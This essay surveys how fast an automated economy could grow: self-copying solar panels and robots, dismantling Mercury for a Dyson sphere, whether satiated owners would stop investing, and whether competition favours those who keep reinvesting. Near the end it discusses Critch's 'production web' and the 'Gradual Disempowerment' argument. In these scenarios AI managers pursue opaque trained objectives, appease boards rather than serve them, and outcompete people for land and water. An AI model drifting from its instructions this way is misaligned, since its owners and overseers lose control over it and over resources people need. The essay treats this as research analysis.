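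Binder has designed a solar power system purely to reproduce quickly. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots would roll out and staple to the ground, and they last one year instead of the usual 25. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Including the energy needed to build the factories, and delays in construction and supply, it would double in about 16 days. If the panels started by supplying today's energy use, they would cover all the Earth's land after about eight doublings, or a little over four months.

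The design depends on perovskite solar cells, which manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. It also gives an upper limit for energy alone. Binder thinks that mining and smelting could probably keep up, but that robots and chips might not.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for robots in two ways. The first compares what factories make with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it would take about two years to replace that capital. Running factories day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how quickly a robot earns back its price. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. The robots would also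 have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour for design and management brings it back down to about one.

Both estimates are loose. Davidson and Hadshar call their piece a rough research note, and they put the initial doubling time at about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. A firmer estimate would have to examine each component separately. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) attempts something closer to this by looking at how long factories take to build and where the parts would come from.

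Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink with practice. In most industries, costs halve with every few doublings of production, so they guess that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. They calculate that 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have ever built. Extending the learning curve that far gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure is absurd, so the extrapolation is weak evidence. They settle on days or weeks as the limit because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals are evidence that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots would need steel and computer chips, which animals don't have to make.

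### Taking Mercury apart

After the first dozen or so doublings, the solar collectors would have to be in space, and most of the material for them would have to come from there too. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines might build a Dyson sphere from material mined on Mercury. Their main subject was how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and they assumed that humanity would want to.

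The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use the power to mine material and launch it into space, where it becomes solar collectors that beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power, and that launching material uses a tenth of that power. They also assumed that half the planet is suitable building material, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. On those assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

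By their figures, a square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy in a year to launch the metal for more than a hundred others. Energy therefore hardly slows the process, and the answer depends mostly on the five-year delay, which they assumed without working through the steps it covers. They also assumed complete automation. The one self-copying machine they describe as fully worked out is a 500-ton space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly.

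Heat is a problem here too. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling Mercury's core, but the surface may be harder to cool. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an online critique of their calculation, if the Sun's whole output reached Mercury as heat, the planet would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000.

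The machines would therefore have to work more slowly. If half the energy went into lifting material and the other half became heat, a surface at 4,000 kelvin could lose heat fast enough to finish the job in about 50 years, and one at 2,000 kelvin in about 840. If only a tenth of the energy went into launching, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, both times could be nine times longer.

Asteroids would be easier to take apart than Mercury, because they have weaker gravity and their heat would escape from many separate bodies. But the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. According to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), the belt could supply a shell one millimetre thick only within about a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, where the shell would reach 1,000 kelvin or more.

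Whether anyone would need to dismantle a planet to surround the Sun with collectors depends on how thin a working collector can be. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a metal film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in place by struts. Enough iron film that thin to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would have about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt, not counting the struts or anything else.

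The collectors would also have to avoid hitting one another. Armstrong and Sandberg did not consider this a major difficulty, but *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of collisions in such swarms, explains that they get harder to avoid as the collectors become larger and more numerous. A full Dyson sphere needs an enormous number of collectors. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests one possible remedy, stacking the orbits in parallel so that they do not cross.

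### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI complains that almost nobody estimates how hard such projects would be, but it names two partial exceptions. It considers Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of the right sort of engineering study, and Binder's solar design the only public study it knows of that also starts from explicit assumptions about AI. It wants more researchers to pick one technology, state how many AI workers they assume and what those workers can do, and then estimate how long the project would take.

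Sceptics say this kind of forecasting never works. As a counterexample, Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that suit its case.

Neither Binder nor Armstrong and Sandberg provide estimates for most of the hard engineering a Dyson sphere would require. They don't work out how much equipment would have to leave the Earth before a factory on Mercury or an asteroid could make all its own parts, including chips. They also don't estimate how long the research would take, or how much of the swarm's output would go into replacing collectors that wear out or collide.

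Armstrong and Sandberg also count the collectors but not the machines that would use the power. Those machines need material and have to keep cool. A complete sphere can lose heat only from its outer surface, so at Mercury's distance from the Sun it would settle at roughly 630 kelvin (about 360°C), which is too hot for ordinary electronics. A sphere further out would be cooler, but doubling its distance from the Sun would quadruple its area.

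These gaps make the timetable much less certain than the number of doublings. If the average doubling took ten years instead of one, capturing the Sun's output would take 440 years instead of 44. That difference is small on an astronomical timescale but would matter to people alive when the expansion began.

### Where exponential growth has to end

An economy that had captured the Sun's whole output could keep growing only by reaching other stars, and it could not travel faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith picture it spreading outwards as a sphere of radius X. The number of stars inside rises with the cube of the radius, so for energy to grow at a rate r, the edge has to move outwards at rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

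X = 3c / r

At 3 percent annual growth, expansion at the speed of light stops keeping up with the economy's energy demand 100 light years out, about 320 years after the economy has used up the Sun's output. At 15 percent, this happens at 20 light years, after about 33 years. At one doubling a year, it happens at 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so an economy growing that fast would have to slow down almost as soon as it had captured the Sun's output. After that, its energy supply could grow no faster than the cube of time.

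Exponential growth in physical output must therefore end regardless of what anyone wants, although the quality and variety of goods might keep improving. The dispute is over where it ends. It could stop after three or four doublings, with everyone rich by today's standards, or after between six and ten, when waste heat makes further growth on Earth too damaging. Growth could also move into space and continue to the forty-fourth doubling, since stopping at the forty-third would leave about half of the Sun's light unused. At one doubling a year, only about 40 years separate the earliest of these stopping points from the last.

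## Whether owners who have enough would stop investing

Calculations of how fast machines can multiply leave out why anyone would want so many. A reader of Binder's series argued that people produce things today because someone ultimately wants them, so as long as humans stay in control, the economy should grow no faster than human wants. The reader doubted that people would buy a car every other day if output doubled every month.

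This demand objection would apply even if everyone were already rich. It therefore differs from the common worry that people without jobs could not afford what the machines make, which governments could deal with by handing out money or shares. People build a steelworks to supply a robot factory, the factory makes robots to build houses, and the houses are worth building because someone wants to live in them. Once everyone has a house they like, nobody needs the extra robots or steel, however fast the machines could copy themselves.

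Another reader compared the situation to a video game in which the player builds ever larger automated factories on an alien planet, regardless of what the native creatures want. The first reader pointed out that this dropped the condition that humans stay in control. Someone then suggested that arms races, or attempts to remake the world to fit a religion or ideology, could keep the economy expanding, since either can use unlimited resources. The first reader agreed that such things could happen but saw them as special scenarios, which people who predict monthly doubling don't usually include in their forecasts.

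That complaint is fair, because anyone who presents runaway growth as a normal continuation of economic life should be able to say who wants it. Military rivals might want it, but many owners would face no military threat and could stop investing whenever they liked.

### What happened when light became cheap

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, illustrates satiation with the history of lighting, an example Imas retells in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. People in 1800 had to spend a day's wage to light their homes. By the 1990s, light was 40,000 times cheaper in real terms, but nobody used 40,000 times as much. Once every room is bright enough, more light is worth almost nothing, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. In Epoch AI's interview *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, Garicano says that if AI made medical and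 legal services free, people would be much better off, but those services would disappear from GDP.

One of Imas's readers looked up the figures and found that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much light as before. If that is right, people came to use vastly more light even as spending on it fell by about two-thirds, so the example gives little support to the demand objection.

People wanted far more light than anyone in 1800 could have guessed, but supplying it took surprisingly little energy. The Living Library's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* uses lighting as an example of cheaper supply leading to greater use, and cites the economist William Nordhaus on efficiency. A Babylonian lamp burning sesame oil gave about 0.06 lumens per watt, and a modern LED gives up to 110. At those efficiencies, 13,000 times as much light takes only seven times as much power, or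 fewer than three doublings.

### Imas's model of falling demand

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether automation could make an economy shrink. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. Self-operating nets replace the fishermen, who move to the coconut groves. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no income and can't buy anything. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners together still want only 200.

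The model behind this story has two kinds of household. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents, which economists call their marginal propensities to consume. Households also buy a baseline amount whatever their income. Firms make only what people will buy, so output Y equals consumption:

Y = B + mY, and therefore Y = B / (1 − m)

Here B is baseline consumption and m is the average propensity to consume, weighted by each group's share of income. Before automation, workers receive 60 percent of income, so m is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62. After automation, they receive 5 percent, so m drops to 0.235.

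| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Prices fall by 30 percent in this example, but people already have nearly all they want, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls mainly because this rise is so small. If baseline consumption doubled instead, output would hardly fall, and if it rose by a factor of more than 2.1, output would grow even with no wages. With the baseline at 40, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below 57 percent. The model's result therefore depends on how much more people would buy if things were cheaper, which is what the demand objection is about.

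In this version, the money that owners save simply goes unused. Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. After automation, keeping output at 100 would require firms to invest more than half of it. Interest rates would normally fall until firms borrowed everything that people wanted to save, but they can fall only so far. Output drops instead, to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion. (The figure of 37 is what the formula gives if baseline consumption is 23 and firms go on investing 15 percent of output.)

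Imas considers it unrealistic for firms to invest half of output unless many more profitable projects appear. In Binder's calculation, however, owners who follow the Ramsey rule reinvest 55 to 60 percent of their surplus. The two economists make different assumptions about what a new machine earns. In Binder's calculation it earns at least 59 percent a year because it helps to make more machines, while in Imas's model it earns nothing unless someone buys what it makes.

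In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell explained how robots could multiply quickly without making their owner richer. If one robot can make a hundred in a year, the interest rate measured in robots is about 10,000 percent. But if robots become so common that each is worth only a hundredth as much relative to, say, a ballet ticket, their owner has gained nothing. Input-output tables can't show how quickly the value of machines would fall.

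Imas doubts that output would shrink. He expects automation to be gradual, people to find new things to want, and governments to intervene, perhaps with a sovereign wealth fund that pays everyone a dividend. He told Patel that output would fall only if rich people reached a hard limit on what they want and left the rest of their money uninvested. Trammell had called the essay "pretty dumb" because its conditions were so implausible, and Imas had replied that the implausibility was the point.

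However, expansion could end without such a slump if owners replaced machines as they wore out but built no extra ones. That wouldn't require idle factories or a collapse in spending, so the arguments against a slump are little help in judging whether growth would level off.

Investment can also fall while people still want more. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement. When software lasts longer, programmers at first earn more, but the stock of old code eventually leaves them little to do. Wages fall, the young save less and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, shows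 that machines needing no labour can also lower output when one firm is the only seller and employer. These results depend on who receives the income or controls the market, and neither requires people to have all they want.

### An economy with no human customers

Some people reject the demand objection altogether, because they see no reason why the customers have to be human. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines as two kinds of entity that supply work and absorb output. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity and spare parts. The accounts balance when

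Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where Xₕ and Xₘ are what humans and machines absorb, Lₕ and Lₘ are the work they do, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity, and T stands for things nobody can make more of, such as land. The number of each kind then grows or shrinks according to how much it absorbs. Nothing goes wrong in the equation if Xₕ is zero. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and that the machines would not need to be conscious.

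Korinek sees this as a danger, because people and machines would compete for whatever is in fixed supply. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he regards companies such as Google and Facebook as early examples of such machines, and notes that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. But those companies had human shareholders and customers, so their spending isn't evidence that machines were already buying things for themselves.

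Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case from population growth in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. When a country's population rises, people produce more and also buy more, and nobody expects the newcomers to run out of customers. Byrnes told a sceptical reader to replace "humans" with "AGIs" in that explanation, meaning AI systems that can do anything people can. If the AIs wanted films and cars, they would buy them from one another. If they wanted to cure cancer or build quantum computers, they would buy what those projects needed. The economy works fine even though Jeff Bezos prefers to spend about $2 billion a year on rockets rather than films. Byrnes accepts that this feedback loop would not run to infinity, but still expects growth "light-years beyond anything in economic history".

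The reader was not convinced, arguing that Bezos can spend his own money on a dream, but lenders and shareholders would panic if every listed company put all its funds into rockets with no thought of profit. The reader added that if AIs spend money on behalf of their owners, what the owners want still matters. Byrnes replied that much of this is bookkeeping. For example, food for slaves counted as a production cost, like fuel for a tractor, but the same food would count as consumption once they were free, though nothing physical had changed.

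Byrnes and Korinek are right that an economy can run without human customers, but their argument doesn't establish whether human owners would choose to run one that way. In each of Byrnes's examples, a human or an AI still wants the result. If the AIs do what their owners ask, and the owners have everything they want, we need a reason to expect the owners to ask for more factories.

### How quickly more consumption stops mattering

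The Ramsey rule already contains an answer, because it assumes that the elasticity of marginal utility, θ, never changes. The matching formula for the benefit a person gets from consumption c, called utility, is

u(c) = b + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

where b is a constant. If θ is 1, the formula becomes b + ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds as much as the one before. If θ is greater than 1, utility approaches a ceiling of b and never reaches it.

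If someone's consumption grows in line with the whole economy until the economy uses the Sun's full output, the first tenfold increase provides only 8 percent of the total benefit when θ is 1. That share rises to 55 percent if θ is 1.35, the average answer in the survey of economists that Binder cites. If θ is 2, it rises to 90 percent, and the remaining 41 doublings together provide only 10 percent.

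That person would still keep investing. Under the Ramsey rule, people weigh a little consumption now against a little more later, and when θ is constant, the result is the same however rich they are. Someone with a thousand houses would give up ten this year to have sixteen more next year, because the houses given up are worth almost as little to them as the houses gained.

A ceiling on utility is therefore not enough to stop growth. It matters how consumption approaches the ceiling. Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), uses a formula that flattens out much faster:

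u(c) = 1 − e^(−c)

Here the elasticity is c, so it rises as people get richer. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives g = (r − ρ)/c, which means consumption rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. With a return of 0.59 and a discount rate of 0.10, growth starts at 49 percent a year when c is 1. It falls to about 5 percent when people are ten times richer and to 0.5 percent when they are a hundred times richer. With consumption rising by that fixed amount, reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 40 trillion years, far longer than the Sun will last.

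The two formulas can give similar results at ordinary incomes but very different predictions for the distant future. Binder's range of 1 to 2 for the elasticity is based on people with today's incomes, and nobody has observed a person consuming a thousand times as much.

Wealthy people might also lose interest in growth because they come to care more about something else, such as living longer. In 2007, the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones assumed that utility has a ceiling to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. A third car adds little to a year that is already good, so a rich person gains more from an extra year of life. As people get richer, they should give up more consumption to live longer.

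The same reasoning makes rich people cautious. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth five times a person's annual consumption. The table shows the largest one-off risk of death that such a person would accept to double their consumption permanently.

| Consumption compared with today | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 12% | 9% |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.8% |
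| 1,000 times | 6% | 0.008% |

With an elasticity of 2, someone a thousand times richer than today would refuse to double their consumption if doing so carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death. If rapid growth brought any risk of war, accidents or losing control of AI, they would want to slow it down. If growth were perfectly safe, they would have little reason to continue but no strong reason to stop. Longer lives could give them more reason to invest, since people who expect to live for centuries have more years to save for.

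### Reasons to invest after having enough

The most ordinary reason is that people might expect new goods. Trammell allows for this by adding a number N, which stands for the range of goods that exist:

u(c) = N(1 − e^(−c/N))

Doubling N doubles the ceiling and also doubles the consumption a person needs to get within, say, 1 percent of it. If inventors kept doubling N, consumption could keep doubling, and growth would be exponential again. Trammell thinks inventors have so far raised N fast enough to keep consumption growing, and that advanced AI would help them continue. He also expects research to take a growing share of resources if new ideas get harder to find, in which case much of the expansion might consist of laboratories and computers.

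New goods don't necessarily need more matter and energy, though. Imas suggests that wealthy people might spend their money on AI companions, virtual reality and longer lives. Some of these would use a lot of computing power, but an effective drug against ageing might need very little material. Trammell also imagines people enlarging their own minds so that they can enjoy more at once, and a very large mind could need much more energy. His historical evidence concerns how long people keep finding things to buy, and the example of lighting shows that this can be only loosely related to energy use.

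Owners might also invest for their children or for a cause. Providing for two children doesn't require a Dyson sphere, unless the owner expects an enormous number of descendants. Causes can require much more capital. People who want to spread a religion or a political view may always need to outspend their opponents. Trammell mentions philanthropists who would turn capital into happy artificial minds. If they valued each new mind as much as the last, they would never have enough capital.

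The desire for rank is another motive that having enough does not remove, as Keynes recognised when he distinguished relative needs from absolute ones. Much competition for rank requires no extra production. For example, two billionaires who want the same painting can push up its price without anyone making anything. But Trammell points out that people also compete by owning impressive businesses or by being the richest. In his view, two people trying to own more machines than each other could in principle be enough to make machines dominate the economy. This would require them to compare the number of machines or power plants they own. If they compared their wealth in dollars, building more machines that were rapidly losing value might not raise either person's rank.

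Finally, some people may value wealth for itself. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share on himself, but would rather the company built data centres. Imas replied that data centres earn high returns now, but that those returns would fall if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted. Rich people would then have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. He also thought that people usually accumulate money to be admired, and that rich industrialists of the past had ended up building libraries. Patel answered that they built them because they were going to die.

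Imas agreed that someone who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake would behave as Patel described, but said "that's just not how preferences usually work". When Patel and Trammell argued that a few exceptions might be enough if wealth were very concentrated, Imas said he had no answer. Trammell thinks such people exist now and have existed before, but never took over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. People who lived indefinitely would not have to leave their money to heirs.

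I think the Zuckerberg example is weak evidence, because a founder might keep his shares for control, for status or to buy things later. Trammell himself asked, "who knows what's going on in their heads?" It is easier to establish how much rich people save than why they save.

### Whether spending would move to human company

If people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend their money on goods and services they value partly because a human provides them. Imas calls this the relational sector. It includes performers, and also doctors who still sit down with patients to explain a result after the paperwork and diagnosis have been automated. In one of his experiments, people paid real money for an art print and valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When Imas's team told them there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply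 and the price of the AI-made one didn't change. He suspects that buyers of a unique print feel a connection with the artist.

Trammell's essay shows how a mild preference of this kind could take over the whole economy. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people, and nobody needs human services to live well. But the number of humans is fixed. When capital (K) is 5 and labor (L) is 1, people spend about half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services. If K then doubles to 10, machine-made goods become so cheap that they take only about 1 percent of spending.

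After making this case, Trammell argues that it probably won't happen. Natural beaches, historical objects, clear flight paths and newly invented goods would stay scarce, along with human attention. Enjoying human services also takes time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't ride with a human driver even for free, and if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may see an evening at a human concert as a waste of time.

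Trammell also expects new products to draw spending away, as they did from Coca-Cola. The original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because competitors invented other drinks instead of making ever more of a single rival. The comparison may not extend to human performers. People still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play it better, and Trammell grants that no invention may ever replace a star footballer.

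The historical record doesn't settle the matter. Forethought's essay cites a study by Joachim Hubmer (2023), which finds that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of US income has nevertheless fallen as the country has grown richer, because people kept finding new uses for capital. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting methods might explain some or all of the fall. Labour has always been necessary for making nearly everything, so its past share is weak evidence of how much people would pay for human company once they no longer needed human work.

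The share of spending that goes to machine-made goods is an imperfect guide to physical expansion. A country could spend 99 percent of its income on concerts, which need musicians and a hall, without building another power plant. But in Trammell's example, the quantity of machine-made goods doubled while their share of spending collapsed. Owners who invested only to consume would not have paid for that doubling, because the value of one more unit fell by a factor of about 150. Machines would be cheaper than ever for anyone with another reason to build.

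## Whether competition favours those who keep reinvesting

If most owners decide they have enough machines and stop reinvesting, while a few continue, those few will own a larger share of the economy every year and eventually nearly all of it. The economy's long-run growth would then depend almost entirely on how much they choose to reinvest.

Suppose two countries have equal stocks of machines and both earn a return of 0.80 a year, which is near the middle of Binder's range. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so their stocks grow as e^(0.80t) and e^(0.40t). After two years, the first country has five times its original stock and the second has 2.2 times, so the first is about twice as large. After ten years, the first is 55 times as large as the second. If the second country then starts reinvesting everything too, the first stays 55 times as large.

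People in the second country consume 55 times as much as they did at the start, but they have lost influence and perhaps the means to defend themselves.

Smaller differences in saving have the same effect over a longer time. Suppose an owner consumes 2 percent of their wealth each year while everyone else reinvests everything, so that the economy grows at the rate of return, r. The owner's wealth grows at r − 0.02, and their share of the economy is

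s(t) = s(0) e^(−0.02t)

The owner's share of total wealth halves every 35 years, whatever the return. The owner's absolute wealth shrinks only if the return is below 2 percent. At a return of 5 percent, that wealth doubles every 23 years.

This example depends on other people consuming nothing. If everyone consumed 2 percent of their wealth, nobody's share would change and the economy would grow a little more slowly.

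### Patience and risk in economic theory

In 1928, Frank Ramsey asked what would happen if some families cared less about the future than others. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying "bliss" and the improvident living at subsistence level. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this. In his model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their wages.

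Under the Ramsey rule, a household's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the return on capital, ρ is the household's discount rate and θ is its elasticity of marginal utility. If two households have an elasticity of 1 and discount rates of 3 and 5 percent, the patient one's consumption grows 2 percentage points faster, so it doubles relative to the other's every 35 years. The patient household's saving also adds to the capital stock, which lowers the return. *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (2019) sets out the standard case with one type of household, in which growth stops once the return after depreciation equals the discount rate. With two types, the return falls to the discount rate of the more patient one. The less patient households then want to spend more than they earn, so they run down their capital until it is gone.

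Becker assumed that households live for ever, or care about their descendants as much as themselves, that their discount rates never change, and that nobody can borrow against future wages. He also assumed that each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before, so the economy in his model stops growing. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital but only replaces what wears out, so his result gives no reason to expect capital to keep growing.

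Expansion continues only if returns on investment hold up, as they do in von Neumann's model. Anyone whose discount rate is below the return then gets richer, though shares of total wealth still diverge. People whose discount rate is above the return would run down their wealth, and in a fully automated economy they would have no wages to live on.

When returns hold up, how hard an owner is to satisfy matters as well as patience. For example, two owners could both earn a return of 0.59 a year and be equally patient, with a discount rate of 0.10. The first has a constant elasticity of 2. The second has the utility formula that flattens out quickly, so its consumption rises by a fixed amount each year. If both start with a consumption of 1, then after 40 years the first consumes about 18,000 and the second about 21. The first owner, who is harder to satisfy, ends up owning nearly everything.

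Real investments are also risky. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive in a market with uncertain returns. They found that, among investors who save at the same rate, wealth ends up with those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. Suppose a venture each year either triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. An investor who stakes everything each year has the highest average wealth, but only a one in 1,024 chance of avoiding ruin for ten years. Someone who stakes half their wealth typically ends up where they started, because each win doubles their wealth and each loss halves it. Staking a quarter gives the highest typical growth, about 6 percent a year. Competition would therefore not favour a country that reinvested everything in one gamble after another.

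### Patient families and foundations

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, applies this reasoning to a fully automated economy. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when rich people accumulated tools such as hammers, the tools became less valuable and the workers needed to use them became more valuable, so wages rose and interest rates fell. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality.

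The starting point would already be very unequal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate after automation, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, the coefficient for income would settle at something like 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people persistently saved more or earned more on their investments, the coefficient would keep rising towards 1.

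In the past, heirs eventually spent most family fortunes. Trammell expects owners to get better at preventing this, through trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital quickly and perhaps through AI agents that follow their instructions indefinitely. Foundations could also outlast families. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow the growth of one earning 50 percent.

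Still, this argument assumes that some owners will keep saving for a very long time. Rich people have tended to save more than poor people, but that doesn't show that their heirs or trustees would keep saving for centuries.

The owners' machines must also keep earning enough to pay for more machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes this financial self-sustenance from technological self-replication, which is the ability of machines to build more machines. If robots lost value as quickly as in Trammell's ballet-ticket example, owners who invest only to consume later would stop investing, and those who want the robots themselves, for an army or for prestige, would end up owning most of them.

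### Companies that trade only with one another

The determined savers might not be people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. For sound business reasons, it replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. Then an automated fund buys the company, which now sells its batteries to other automated companies for their lorries. Once all companies operate this way, the economy mines, builds and grows without serving anybody.

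In Alexander's simplest version, one company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys the robots to produce steel. Together they fill the universe with steel and robots. The production side works, as in the earlier steel-and-robot example, but Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve a human want, directly or indirectly. He thought a rich person could pay to set up a closed loop but saw no reason why anyone would.

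He did suggest one way it could happen gradually. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine could end up producing something no person has any use for. He said he did not know how much of an economy could end up like this.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario driven by competition rather than accident. Companies adopt software that manages staff and makes deals, and those that keep people in charge fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the web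 uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In the third, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, which Critch takes to show that fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, because competitors would take over its role.

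However, competition is not enough to produce this ending. A company can automate everything, reinvest heavily and still belong to shareholders who can later ask for the proceeds. If its AI managers do what the shareholders want, they will pay out when told to, and they will notice if the shareholders are running out of water. So Critch's story also needs a loss of control. In it, the companies' real objectives come from their training and are opaque. Boards might also give up regular checks on their AI managers because rivals that skip the checks can move faster. Competition could plausibly weaken control this way, but that depends on how far AI systems stray from their instructions when nobody is checking.

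In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They argue that these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed human work to function. About 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Once machines can do the work, they argue, decision-makers in every institution come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to rivals.

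Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the owner who consumes 2 percent a year. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

A shrinking share of wealth can leave an owner able to buy less of some things. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, the amount of land the 2 percent owner could buy also halves every 35 years, even as the number of robots they could buy grows rapidly. A shrinking share therefore matters a great deal for buying anything in fixed supply, but little for buying goods that machines can make more of. People who already own enough land and can keep it would avoid this problem.

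*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital and the AI systems respect human property. People may be fairly equal to one another, but their share of the total still tends towards zero, and the benefits of faster growth go to the AI systems. This outcome requires AI systems that own capital themselves, or control it so completely that human ownership has no practical effect.

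### Competition for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson has developed this argument furthest for space colonisation. In *The Great Filter*, he argues that competition among colonists should push economic growth to the maximum feasible rate, citing a 1990 study by Hansson and Stuart. Colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to multiply become outnumbered.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turns this into a model. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. The number of seeds from each oasis that survive the journey is

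G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for launching, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that colonists must launch for one to arrive. Faster seeds cost more, and colonists who leave sooner have had less time to build up resources.

If G is greater than 1 at the frontier, a group of colonists can give up some of its surviving seeds for speed and pull ahead of everyone else without dying out. Its descendants then become the frontier. This continues until G is exactly 1, so frontier colonists use everything they have for speed, and on average only one seed from each oasis survives. A colony that kept some resources for its own enjoyment would fall behind.

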